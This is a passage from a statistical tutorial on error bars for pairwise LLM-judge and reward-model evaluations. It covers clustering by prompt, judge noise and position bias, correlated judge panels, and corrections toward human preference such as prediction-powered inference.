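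Shared responses only partly explain this correlation. As in the earlier table of nine verdicts, half of the pairs of verdicts on a prompt have no response in common. These verdicts would be uncorrelated in a single-prompt table, but across many prompts they are correlated because an easy prompt makes both more likely to be correct. An average correlation of 0.3 could consist of 0.2 between verdicts with no shared response and 0.4 between verdicts with one. Prompts, preferred responses and rejected responses would then each contribute 20% of the variance of a single verdict, and the interaction 40%. With a verdict variance of 0.16, the nested formula gives 0.032/200 + 0.032/600 + 0.032/600 + 0.064/1,800 = 0.000302, so the standard error is again 1.7 points.

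### When the evaluator needs the separate parts

If the claim concerns only the prompts in the benchmark, the set of prompts is fixed and σ²_P/m drops out of the variance, which lowers the standard error in the example from 1.7 to 1.2 points. To estimate this standard error, the evaluator computes the variance of each U_p from that prompt's table, adds the m variances, takes the square root and divides by m. This requires at least two responses on each side of every table. With only one, the evaluator cannot separate variation between prompts from variation between responses, but s_U/√m is a safe choice because it is too large on average.

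With so few responses per prompt, the choice of estimator matters more than it did for a 50 × 50 table. In the example, the row-and-column method would make the standard error for fixed prompts 12% too large, and adding prompts would not reduce this error because the bias is the same for each one. The unbiased estimate from disjoint comparisons is the better choice. It can be negative for some prompts, but its sum over 200 prompts rarely is. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* shows the same problem on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, with five answers per question. Without a correction for the small number of answers, estimates of the variance between questions had a relative error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

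An evaluator may also run only some of a benchmark's prompts to save money, but still want to estimate the score for the whole benchmark. For M prompts out of N₀, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) multiplies the usual between-prompt term by 1 − M/N₀. Running 400 of 805 prompts roughly halves the term, and running all 805 removes it.

Prompt clustering remains unbiased with as few as five prompts, but the estimate is unreliable. For roughly normal prompt averages, the relative error of s_U is about 1/√(2(m − 1)), which is 5% for 200 prompts and 35% for five. The multiplier for a 95% interval also rises from 1.96 to 2.78 with five prompts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial, illustrates the problem with simulated data. Its estimate of the variance between four wordings of a scoring prompt was 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Separating the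 terms does not solve this problem, but it lets the evaluator report a precise interval for the prompts at hand and admit that the interval for new prompts is wide.

**Pairs that cross prompts.** Some metrics pool responses to different prompts. An ROC curve for the pooled rewards of all responses, for example, compares a correct response to one prompt with incorrect responses to every other prompt. Then no prompt has an average of its own. The evaluator can instead work with each prompt's total influence on the score:

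1. For each response, take the mean of all its comparisons and subtract U.
2. Divide the result by the number of correct responses if the response is correct, and by the number of incorrect responses if it is not.
3. Add up these values within each prompt.
4. Square the m totals, add them, multiply by m/(m − 1) and take the square root.

*Sample size determination for win statistics in cluster-randomized trials* (2025) applies theory of this kind, from a 2005 paper by Lee and Dehling, to trials that assign whole groups of patients to one treatment. In those trials, each group contributes to only one side of the comparison. A prompt usually contributes to both sides because it has both correct and incorrect responses, so the values of both kinds have to be added before squaring.

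Pooling responses across prompts also changes the quantity being estimated. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared a judge's scores with reference scores for responses to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The correlation was 0.47 across all responses but only 0.27 within prompts, because both scores tended to be high or low on the same prompts. A developer who uses the judge to choose among four responses to one prompt needs the within-prompt correlation. On that task, the judge achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would achieve.

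This percentage is a ratio of two averages, so the mean-and-deviation formula does not apply directly. Landesberg computed the interval, 18.9% to 23.3%, with a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts with all their responses. This is the bootstrap version of prompt clustering, and it works for any score that the evaluator can recompute from a resampled list of prompts.

### More prompts or more responses?

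Planning an evaluation also requires the separate terms. Suppose the evaluator can generate a fixed total number of responses, new prompts cost nothing, and both sides get n responses per prompt. Minimising the nested formula gives

n = √(Var(c)/σ²_P)

For a single pool, Gong and colleagues obtain a similar rule, 1 + √(c₃/c₁). In the reward-model example, n is √2, and one and two responses per side are equally good. The table shows five ways to allocate 1,200 responses with those variance components, with standard errors in percentage points.

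| Prompts | Responses per side | Comparisons | Naive standard error | Standard error for new prompts | Standard error for the same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.46 |
| 300 | 2 | 1,200 | 1.15 | 1.63 | 1.26 |
| 200 | 3 | 1,800 | 0.94 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 6 | 3,600 | 0.67 | 2.11 | 1.12 |
| 50 | 12 | 7,200 | 0.47 | 2.75 | 1.07 |

From the first row of the table to the last, the naive standard error falls by more than two thirds, while the true standard error for new prompts rises by more than two thirds. An evaluator who chose the design with the most pairs would therefore get the least precise estimate for new prompts.

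Without an interaction, another response to the same prompt never reduces the variance more than a response to a new prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this result for a fixed number of responses, showing that one response per prompt minimises the variance.

Benchmarks have a limited number of prompts, so extra responses may be the only way to gain precision. How much they help depends on σ²_P. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang measured *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions and corresponds to σ²_P, and *prediction noise*, which comes from the different answers a model gives to the same question, for a very large number of model pairs. For differences in accuracy between two models on the same questions, prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was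 typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, tested on SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about one sixth.

Averaging several answers per question can make a small benchmark much more sensitive. For HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, Wang estimates that a gap between two typical models has to be about 8 percentage points to be significant with one answer per question, and 2 to 4 points with many. The balance between data noise and prediction noise depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. On the code benchmark CRUXEval, data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while total noise was similar at both temperatures.

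Studies of individual scores, rather than differences between models, find the reverse. Landesberg attributes 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores to prompts. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that variation among repeated responses from one model to one prompt accounted for 11% to 34% of the variance. These results are compatible with Wang's because a hard question lowers both models' scores, so its effect largely cancels in the difference between them.

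A pairwise verdict also compares two responses to the same prompt, so the prompt's general difficulty should matter less for win rates than for scores. But Wang's data come only from tests that mark answers correct or incorrect. A difference in correctness is A's score minus B's, so it has no interaction between the two responses, whereas a judge's verdict usually has a large one. An evaluator planning a pairwise study should run a pilot with at least two responses per model and prompt. Subtracting the average of the unbiased within-prompt variance estimates from s²_U then gives an estimate of σ²_P.

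### Reward-model benchmarks

The choice of cluster depends on how a benchmark reuses its material, and the prompt is not always the right one.

| Source of the benchmark | Prompts | Verdicts per prompt | Suitable cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (RM-Bench) | 1,327 | 9 | Prompt; for code, the underlying problem |
| *RewardBench 2*, without its Ties domain | 1,763 | 1 | Prompt |
| *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, correctness part | 2,555 | 5 | Original benchmark question |
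| *RMGAP* | 13,164 | 3 | Group of 12 prompts that share four responses |

RM-Bench has nine comparisons per prompt, 11,943 in all. The best reward model in the original study was about 70% accurate. If every comparison counts equally, the naive standard error of that accuracy is 0.4 points. The standard error would be 1.3 points if all nine verdicts on a prompt always agreed, and the correct value depends on how often they agree.

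The nested formula would give the wrong result here, because the three responses on each side are one answer in three styles. Prompt clustering is still valid, since it makes no assumption about the responses within a prompt. It also works for *hard accuracy*, the share of correct verdicts when the rejected response has the more elaborate style, and for the gap between hard and easy accuracy. For each measure, the evaluator first computes one number per prompt.

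RM-Bench's 228 code prompts come from HumanEvalPack, which contains 164 problems in six programming languages. Some of the prompts must therefore be versions of the same problem, so clustering standard errors by problem is safer than clustering by prompt.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, four language models answered questions from the same five benchmarks, with a separate random selection of questions for each model. The same question can therefore appear up to four times with different responses. The five pairs sampled from one set of responses may also have responses in common. Clustering by original question accounts for both kinds of overlap.

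In *RMGAP*, each group of 12 prompts shares four candidate responses in different styles. Each response is preferred for the three prompts that call for its style and rejected for the other nine. Suppose a reward model ignores the prompt and always gives the first response the highest reward. It is right on the three prompts that call for that response's style, and wrong on the other nine whenever it compares the first response with the preferred one. It gets exactly half of each group's 36 comparisons right, so its accuracy has no sampling error, and both the naive and the prompt-clustered standard errors are too large. Both are too small for a model that adapts well to some groups and badly to others. Clustering by group gives a suitable standard error in both cases.

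### Weighting pairs or prompts equally

If the number of pairs differs between prompts, the average over all pairs and the average over prompts estimate different quantities. Suppose a benchmark has 32 responses to each prompt and compares every correct response with every incorrect one. A prompt with 16 correct responses has 256 pairs, and a prompt with four has 112. If half the prompts are of the first kind, with 70% accuracy, and half are of the second, with 85%, the average over prompts is 77.5% and the average over pairs is 74.6%.

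The average over prompts describes performance on a typical prompt, while the average over pairs gives most weight to prompts that the model answers correctly about half the time. Evaluators rarely choose this second weighting deliberately. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* gives every prompt equal weight in its accuracy metric by taking five pairs from each. To compute the standard error of an average over pairs, the evaluator multiplies each deviation U_p − U by the prompt's number of pairs, squares and adds the results, multiplies the sum by m/(m − 1), takes the square root and divides by the total number of pairs.

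Weights can change a score by far more than its standard error. Huang found that 69.4% of pairs of entries on the AssistantBench leaderboard had scores within five percentage points of each other when all pairs were weighted equally. The share fell to 52.2% when Huang gave each pair of model names equal weight and left out pairs of entries with the same model name.

*RewardBench 2* adds another level of weighting, because its final score is the unweighted mean of the scores on six domains of different sizes. The top reward model in the paper has a mean accuracy of 84.7% over the five domains that use plain accuracy, but it is right on 89.2% of their prompts. The standard error of the five-domain mean is the square root of the sum of the domains' squared standard errors, divided by five, which gives 1.0 percentage point. About half of the mean's variance comes from the domain on following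 precise instructions, which has only 160 of the 1,763 prompts. Adding prompts to that domain would therefore reduce the standard error most.

### A fixed baseline response

Many evaluations, the best known being AlpacaEval, compare each model with one stored response per prompt. AlpacaEval's score is the fraction of times a strong language model prefers a model's outputs to those of a reference model (*RainbowPO*, 2024). AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts by default (*SP^2DPO*, 2026), and its software reports the standard error of the mean next to each win rate (*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, 2024).

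With one verdict per prompt, the ordinary standard error of the mean is the same as the standard error clustered by prompt. For the 805 prompts and a win rate of 50% without ties, it is 1.8 percentage points. It accounts for the variation from drawing new prompts and a new response from both models. One baseline response per prompt is enough for this, because each prompt has a separate response and variation in the baseline's quality is already part of the spread of the verdicts.

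An interval *conditional on the baseline* treats the 805 prompts and stored texts as fixed, so only the model's responses vary. With n₁ responses from the model to each prompt, the variance is (σ²₁₀ + Var(c))/(m·n₁). If the components have the same shares as in the reward-model example, the standard error for one response per prompt falls from 1.8 to 1.4 points. Estimating this standard error requires at least two model responses per prompt, which the standard procedure does not collect.

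The conditional interval suits a developer who tests successive versions of a model against the same stored reference responses. It does not support the claim that the model is better than the reference model itself, because the reference model might produce better responses if sampled again.

To compare two models that were each judged against the same baseline, the evaluator takes the difference between their verdicts on each prompt, as for two judges of the same table. If the two sets of verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 and both win rates are near 50%, the difference in win rates has a standard error of 1.8 points. Treating the win rates as independent would give 2.5 points. Similarly, Wang notes that on leaderboards the difference between two similar models can be much less noisy than the difference between either model and the reference, so an error bar for each model against the reference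 cannot replace a direct comparison.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced an adjusted win rate, which uses a regression instead of a plain average of verdicts to estimate the result if both responses had the same length. To account for the uncertainty of the adjustment, an evaluator can resample prompts and refit the regression each time.

### Related prompts

Prompt clustering assumes that the prompts are independent. Questions about the same passage, or translations of one question, break this assumption, so the cluster should be the whole group of related prompts. The evaluator subtracts U from every prompt average and sums the results within each group. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared group totals, multiplied by √(G/(G − 1)) for G groups and divided by m. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison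 on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated 250 groups of 8 to 24 questions with three strengths of dependence. The standard errors that allowed for groups were on average 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the naive ones.

For broad subjects the evidence is more mixed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro into its 14 subjects and tested whether the benchmark was large enough to detect the gaps between neighbouring models with 80% probability. It was too small for four of the nine gaps when questions were treated as independent, and for six after allowing for correlation within subjects. The largest change was for the models in fourth and fifth place, which were 6.6 percentage points apart. Their gap was concentrated in a few subjects, so the required number of questions rose from 432 to 13,621. The gap was about 15 standard errors under independence and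 2.6 after the correction.

There are only fourteen groups, and the result depends on how they are defined. The count stayed at four with random groups, rose to five when each subject was split in half, and rose to nine when questions were grouped by difficulty. But the difficulty levels came from the same models' results, so they are a poor guide to how the questions were sampled.

Whether to cluster by subject depends on the target, as it does for prompts. If the claim is about knowledge in general, the 14 subjects are a small sample from a longer list, and differences between them add uncertainty. If the claim is about these 14 subjects in their current proportions, those differences are part of the target, so the evaluator can compute the variance within each subject and combine the results. The gap between fourth and fifth place is then not in doubt.

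## What do the judge's randomness and mistakes add?

The formulas so far treat a verdict as a fixed function of two responses. A real judge can give different verdicts on the same pair, favour whichever response comes first, and disagree with people in a consistent direction. In a full table, random variation between verdicts barely affects the standard error. The standard error does not measure consistent disagreement with people, so a score with a small standard error can still be badly wrong.

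### Random variation between calls

Let h(x, y) now stand for the judge's expected verdict on a pair, averaged over all the verdicts it might return. A single verdict is h(x, y) plus an error with mean zero. If the evaluator makes a separate call for each pair, these errors are independent, and each has weight 1/(n₁n₂) in the win rate, like an interaction component. Write ω² for the average variance of repeated verdicts on one pair and R for the number of calls per pair. Then

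**Var(U) = σ²₁₀/n₁ + σ²₀₁/n₂ + [Var(c) + ω²/R]/(n₁n₂)**

Take two equally good models with 50 responses each, and suppose the judge reverses 10% of the correct verdicts at random. Its expected verdict is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the correct verdict. The factor 0.8 multiplies the variances of both projections and of the interaction by 0.64, so each falls from 0.083 to 0.053. The reversals add ω² = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09:

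Var(U) = 0.0533/50 + 0.0533/50 + (0.0533 + 0.09)/2,500 = 0.00219

The standard error is 4.7 percentage points. Repeating every judgement without limit removes the 0.09 but lowers the standard error only to 4.6 points. Using the calls to judge new responses lowers it more. A table with 71 responses per model takes about as many calls as judging the 50 × 50 table twice, and its standard error is 3.9 points.

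With an error-free judge, the score has a larger standard error, 5.8 points, but the noisy judge's smaller standard error does not make its score more informative. Random reversals pull the win rate towards one half, so a true win rate of 60% becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 58%. The lead over 50% and the standard error shrink in nearly the same proportion, so the lead is about 1.7 standard errors with either judge.

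Averaging repeated verdicts does not remove this pull, because the average for a pair tends to 0.9 or 0.1 instead of 1 or 0. Taking the majority of many verdicts removes it if the judge is right more often than wrong on each pair. The target is then 60% again, and the standard error returns to 5.8 points.

The row-and-column method needs no change for a noisy judge. It counts the judge's random variation twice, as it does the interaction, which makes the standard error 1.3% too large in this example.

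Repeated calls to the judge help more when each response appears in only one comparison. With 805 prompts, one verdict per prompt and a win rate near 50%, the judge's reversals account for 0.09 of the verdict variance of 0.25. Repeating the calls without limit would lower the standard error from 1.8 to 1.4 percentage points.

Lowering the judge's sampling temperature makes its repeated verdicts agree without making them correct. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* tested Qwen3.6-27B with 48 wordings of the judging instructions. When the temperature fell from 1 to 0, the probability that two identical calls disagreed dropped from 35% to 0.6%, but the variation between wordings rose almost fivefold. Suppose a judge slightly favours one response under one wording and the other response under another. At temperature 1 it gives mixed verdicts under both wordings, while at 0 it gives consistent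 verdicts under each wording that contradict those under the other.

At temperature zero, the judge's error on each pair is fixed, so repeated calls no longer reduce it. If these errors are unrelated from one pair to the next, they belong to the interaction component and contribute as much to the standard error as random reversals did.

### Presentation order

Many judges change their verdict when the two responses swap places. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) showed each of four judges 1,200 pairs in both orders and required them to pick a winner. The swap changed the winner in 24% of pairs for the most stable judge and 53% for the least stable. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares responses that contain advertising, eight judges were inconsistent in 31% of cases on average.

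*Who Judges Matters* (2026) found different winners in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the two responses was swapped. Random choice alone cannot explain a rate above 50%. If a judge picks its preferred response with probability p in each order, independently, the two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. At least some of the judges in that panel must therefore have been influenced by the order of the responses.

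Repeating the call with the responses in the same order does not remove position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that the share of wins for one position differed from 50% by 0.2 to 19.2 percentage points, depending on the judge. Two judges with gaps above 10 points, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test–retest reliability above 0.95, so their biased verdicts barely changed when the call was repeated.

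The effect on a win rate depends on how the evaluator orders the two responses. Suppose a judge picks the first response on a random 30% of pairs and is right on the rest. The table shows the results for 50 responses per model, with the standard error calculated for equally good models.

| Order of the responses | Calls | Score of equally good models | Score at a true win rate of 60% | Standard error |
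|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always first | 2,500 | 65% | 72% | 4.1 points |
| Random for each pair | 2,500 | 50% | 57% | 4.1 points |
| Both orders, averaged | 5,000 | 50% | 57% | 4.1 points |

If the judge always sees A's response first, the result for two equally good models is 3.6 standard errors away from even. Random order removes this bias. In a full table, it is also almost as precise as judging both orders and needs half as many judgments. The evaluator must draw the order separately for each pair, because using one order for a whole row, meaning every comparison of one A response, turns the position effect into variation between rows and raises the standard error to 4.6 points.

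Neither random nor balanced order restores the true win rate of 60%. When the judge follows position, its verdicts in the two orders average to one half, which pulls the score towards 50%. *Who Judges Matters* likewise notes that balancing the orders removes the position effect but also weakens the measured preference.

Evaluators sometimes discard pairs on which the judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses. This changes what is being estimated, because a judge is probably less stable on close pairs, and the remaining pairs then overstate the difference between the models. Counting an inconsistent pair as one half keeps every pair in the average. The choice can change results substantially. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, votes balanced across the two orders sometimes split evenly, and treating those splits as abstentions instead of settling them by coin flip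 changed the estimated effect of temperature on Qwen's accuracy by 9.84 percentage points.

### One judge or a panel

When one judge supplies all the verdicts, its consistent preferences are part of h(x, y). A judge that favors long answers raises a wordy model's win rate throughout the table, so the spread of the row and column means does not reveal this bias. The confidence interval is therefore for the win rate that this judge, with this prompt, would give on new responses.

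Other judges may give very different verdicts on the same pairs. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges make the same pairwise comparisons of texts about political ideology. Across prompt wordings and temperatures, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the response labelled A in 5% to 15% of comparisons, GPT-4o in 22% to 34%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55% to 71%. The average of 34% describes none of them well. Ordinary intervals from single judges contained this average only 24% of the time, and intervals that allowed for more sources of variance did so 31% of the time. Position bias was part of the problem. In a pilot, the judges picked the response labelled B about 81% of the time. In the full study, Messing balanced the orders and adjusted for position, but the judges still picked B 66% of the time.

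Generalizing to judges beyond those used requires a panel of judges, treated as a third sampled factor. Suppose J judges each evaluate the whole table, and let σ²_J be the variance of the win rates they each produce. The Hoeffding decomposition then has a judge component, which adds σ²_J/J to the variance regardless of the number of responses, and smaller terms for interactions between judges and responses. If the judges' win rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error in the noisy-judge example rises from 4.7 to 6.8 points with one judge and to 5.5 with three.

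Three judges give a very poor estimate of σ²_J. The judges in a panel are also rarely a random sample from any population, which is why Messing treats judge models as fixed choices. With a small panel, it is most defensible to report each judge's win rate with its own standard error and to limit the claim to those judges.

Judges in a panel also tend to make the same mistakes. The usual measure of this overlap is the effective panel size, k/(1 + (k − 1)r̄), where k is the number of judges and r̄ is the mean correlation between their errors. The denominator is the design effect for groups of size k. However many judges the panel has, its effective size cannot exceed 1/r̄.

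*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one text follows from another. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 questions, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such case. The panel was roughly equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and a check on pairwise preferences gave 2.0.

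Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ran ten judges (five open-weight models, each with two prompt styles) on 1,133 preference pairs. They also tested three frontier models from different companies on 400 pairs.

| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
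| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The frontier judges were 91% to 93% accurate but had the most strongly correlated errors. Wrong reference labels could explain part of this, since a mislabelled pair counts as an error for every judge that answers it correctly. If 5% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently made real mistakes on another 5% of pairs, the measured accuracy would be about 90% and the error correlation 0.45. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors hardly changed the correlation in their open-weight panel, but those judges were only about 63% accurate and made many mistakes of their own.

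Effective size describes the variance of the panel's average error, not the panel's accuracy. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 on the same 400 pairs, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone.

An evaluator who counts every vote as an independent observation repeats the mistake behind the naive standard error. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs, with ten votes per pair, and tested whether the judges preferred the better responses. On questions from one domain of RewardBench 2, the test was significant in 79% of samples when it pooled all 1,000 votes, but in only 52% when it used one average per pair. The gap was at most two percentage points in the mathematics and precise-instruction domains. If responses recur across pairs, the pair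 averages are not independent either, so the evaluator should average the votes in each cell of the table and then apply the row-and-column method.

### Where to spend the judging budget

Messing also measured how much each part of the judging process contributes to the variance. The study crossed 150 ideology items with five wordings of the instructions, three temperatures, three judges and eight repeated calls. This made 54,000 calls for each of two scoring methods, pairwise comparison and a rating from 1 to 5.

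| Source of variance in a single score | Pairwise | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 13.1% | 72.4% |
| Judge model | 20.7% | 1.7% |
| Item × judge | 29.7% | 12.8% |
| Item × wording | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Residual, mainly repeated calls | 31.4% | 9.1% |

The number of judges mattered much more for pairwise comparisons than for ratings. Using one judge instead of three roughly doubled the variance of the pairwise average but raised the variance of the rating average by only 23%. Doubling the number of items reduced the pairwise variance by 42%, and adding two more wordings reduced it by 5%. Five more repeated calls made almost no difference. The residual was the largest component of a single verdict's variance, but the variance formula divides it by the total number of calls.

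Messing found a similar result for 141 safety judgements. Disagreement between judges about particular items made up 44% of the variance, and relying on one judge slightly more than doubled the variance of the mean. Wording may have a larger effect in practice, because a language model wrote most of the variants as paraphrases of one instruction.

A small pilot can cheaply identify the main sources of variance. Messing used 4,050 pairwise calls, costing about $16, to predict the variance of the full design to within 5.8%. For ratings, the same kind of pilot underestimated the variance by 25.5%. Both pilots were subsets of the full data, so predictions for new data could be less accurate.

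These projections divide the item variance by the number of items, which is correct if the items are independent. In an all-pairs table, the items are pairs that share responses, so they are not independent. The evaluator must first split the item variance into the parts due to A's responses, B's responses and their interaction, then divide each part by its own sample size. The same applies to the variance from disagreement between judges about items.

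### When the target is human preference

Most evaluators use a language-model judge as a substitute for people. The target is then the probability that people prefer A's response, and the judge's win rate can differ from it by any amount. Collecting more responses narrows the confidence interval around the judge's win rate but doesn't reduce this difference.

This can happen even when the judge has a high rate of agreement with people. Arawjo simulated significance tests on raw judge scores and found too many false positives. For many agreement measures, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A comparison between two models depends on whether the judge's remaining errors favour one of them, which an agreement rate does not measure.

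**Sensitivity and specificity.** One correction uses the judge's error rates. For verdicts without ties, let q₁ be the probability that the judge picks A when people prefer A, and q₀ the probability that it picks B when people prefer B. If p is the judge's win rate for A and θ is the human one, then p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + 1 − q₀. Solving for θ gives the estimator in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which goes back to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on imperfect diagnostic tests:

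θ̂ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge favours A's style, with q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.75. If people like both models equally, the judge gives A a win rate of 60%, and the correction returns it to (0.60 − 0.25)/0.70 = 50%.

The evaluator has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from human labels, which adds uncertainty. If people preferred A in m₁ of the labelled pairs and B in m₀, the variance is approximately

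[Var(p) + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses p(1 − p)/n for Var(p), which assumes independent verdicts. With 50 responses per model and 100 separate labelled pairs of each kind, this formula gives a standard error of 3.7 points if n is the number of comparisons. Replacing the formula with the U-statistic variance gives 6.8 points. The correction removes the bias from the judge's mistakes, but even if q₁ and q₀ were known exactly, the standard error would be 5.9 points, slightly above the 5.8 points for an error-free judge.

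Dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 makes the result unstable when the judge is only slightly better than chance. The method also assumes that the error rates in the labelled pairs apply to the table. This may not hold if the labels come from a different pair of models, because a judge's bias towards one model's style depends on which models it compares.

**Prediction-powered inference.** Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the average instead of the error rates. The estimate is the judge's average over many unlabelled pairs, minus the average difference between judge and human on n labelled pairs. They call this difference the *rectifier*. With N unlabelled pairs, the variance is

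Var(judge − human)/n + Var(judge)/N

The estimator is unbiased even if the judge is poor, provided the labelled and unlabelled pairs are independent samples from the same population. If the populations differ, it can fail even when the error-rate correction works. For example, if people prefer A in 50% of the labelled pairs but 70% of the pairs in the table, the judge with q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.75 gives A a score of 74% on the table. The judge overstates the preference for A by an average of 10 points in the labelled pairs, so the prediction-powered estimate is 74% − 10 points = 64%, whereas the error-rate correction gives the correct 70%.

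An evaluator who can choose which pairs people label should draw them at random from the table itself, because prediction-powered inference then needs no assumption about the judge's error rates. The error-rate correction is more useful when the labels come from an earlier evaluation and the evaluator has good reason to think those rates have stayed the same.

Adding a judge's labels to human labels often reduces the standard error only modestly. Suppose the judge and people each prefer A half the time, all pairs are independent, and people label 200 of them. Human labels alone give a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. With a judge that agrees with people on 80% of pairs and a very large unlabelled sample, prediction-powered inference reduces this to 3.2 points. If the judge agrees on only 75% of pairs, the standard error is 3.5 points, the same as with human labels alone.

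A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. The variance is then (1 − ρ²) times that of human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's and people's verdicts. In this example ρ is twice the agreement rate, minus one, so 80% agreement gives ρ = 0.6 and a standard error of 2.8 points, the same precision as about 310 human labels without the judge, instead of 200.

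In the tests by Norman and colleagues, the 21 judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of the comparisons that people had not marked as ties. Under the same assumptions, 85% agreement makes each human label worth about two. Kohli cites a theorem by Dorner and colleagues that sets a similar limit. If the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

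Results on real preferences can be worse. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested PPI++ with 100 to 500 human labels drawn from 5,360 comparisons. PPI++ was only marginally better than using the human labels alone, because the language model's preferences correlated weakly with people's. A method that relied on the model only where it was likely to match people did better. Arawjo recommends at least 15 human labels and a ρ² of at least 0.4 (about 82% agreement in the balanced case), and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use.

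### Human scores for individual responses

In some evaluations, people score individual responses and the evaluator computes a pairwise statistic from the scores. *Semi-Supervised U-statistics* (Kim, Wasserman and colleagues, 2024) uses the Hoeffding decomposition to extend the correction to this case.

Suppose people score n responses from a single pool and N further responses have no human score. Let U be the ordinary U-statistic of the n scores. Let g(x) be a prediction, from the text or a judge's score, of a response's expected kernel value against a random opponent. The estimator is

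U − (2/n)·Σ g(xᵢ) + (2/(n + N))·Σ g(xᵢ)

where the first sum runs over the scored responses and the second over all of them. If the scored responses happen to be unusually strong, the first sum is too high and the estimator lowers U accordingly. The factor 2 is the one in the weight 2/n of each response's projection.

For any fixed g, the two added terms cancel on average, so a poor prediction costs precision but does not cause bias. With the best possible g, the variance for large n is close to

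4·(unexplained variance)/n + 4·(explained variance)/(n + N)

The two variances add up to σ²₁, the variance of the projection, and g explains the second. If a judge's score explains half of σ²₁, 100 scored responses and 10,000 unscored ones are about as informative as 198 scored responses.

The evaluator usually has to learn g from the same human scores. Kim and colleagues do this by cross-fitting, learning g on one part of the data and applying it to another. They prove that no estimator has a smaller mean squared error than theirs in large samples, provided that regularity conditions hold and the learned g approaches the best one. Their main result requires a non-zero projection variance. For kernels that take two responses, they give a modified estimator that also improves on the ordinary U-statistic when this variance is zero.

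**Choosing which responses to score.** Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, let the evaluator pick the responses that are most worth a human score. Each response i gets a score with a known probability πᵢ. The estimator has two parts:

1. Compute the U-statistic on all responses, with predicted scores in place of human ones.
2. For each pair in which both responses have a human score, subtract the kernel value for the predicted scores from the value for the human scores, and divide the difference by πᵢπⱼ. Add up the results and divide by the number of all pairs.

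The division compensates for the pairs that lack human scores. With human scores for 100 of 1,000 responses, only about 1% of the pairs have scores for both responses. Very small probabilities would give a few pairs very large weights, so Wang and colleagues mix their sampling rule with uniform sampling and replace the fixed number of pairs in step 2 with the sum of the weights.

Their best sampling rule, which follows from the first-order projection, scores each response with probability proportional to the typical error in its predicted projection, rather than in its predicted score. A large error in the score of an excellent response may hardly change how often it wins, while a small error in a score near the middle can affect many comparisons.

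Wang and colleagues compared active sampling with a U-statistic of randomly chosen human labels. Active sampling needed about 60% fewer labels to estimate income inequality and about 20% fewer to estimate a rank statistic of blood measurements. The example closest to judge evaluation is Kendall's tau between human and GPT-3.5 ratings of the political leaning of news articles. Active sampling again needed about 20% fewer labels, but only about 10% fewer than random sampling that used the same predictions. Coverage was close to the nominal 90% in all three cases. For a small evaluation, a 10% reduction in labels may not justify the added complexity. The theory also requires a non-zero projection variance.

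### Human labels on pairs that share responses

Both U-statistic methods assume one human label per response, but human preferences are usually labels on pairs of responses. Labelled pairs that share a response are not independent, just as the judge's verdicts on such pairs are not. For example, if the judge overrates a long, repetitive response, it will probably disagree with people in several comparisons that involve that response.

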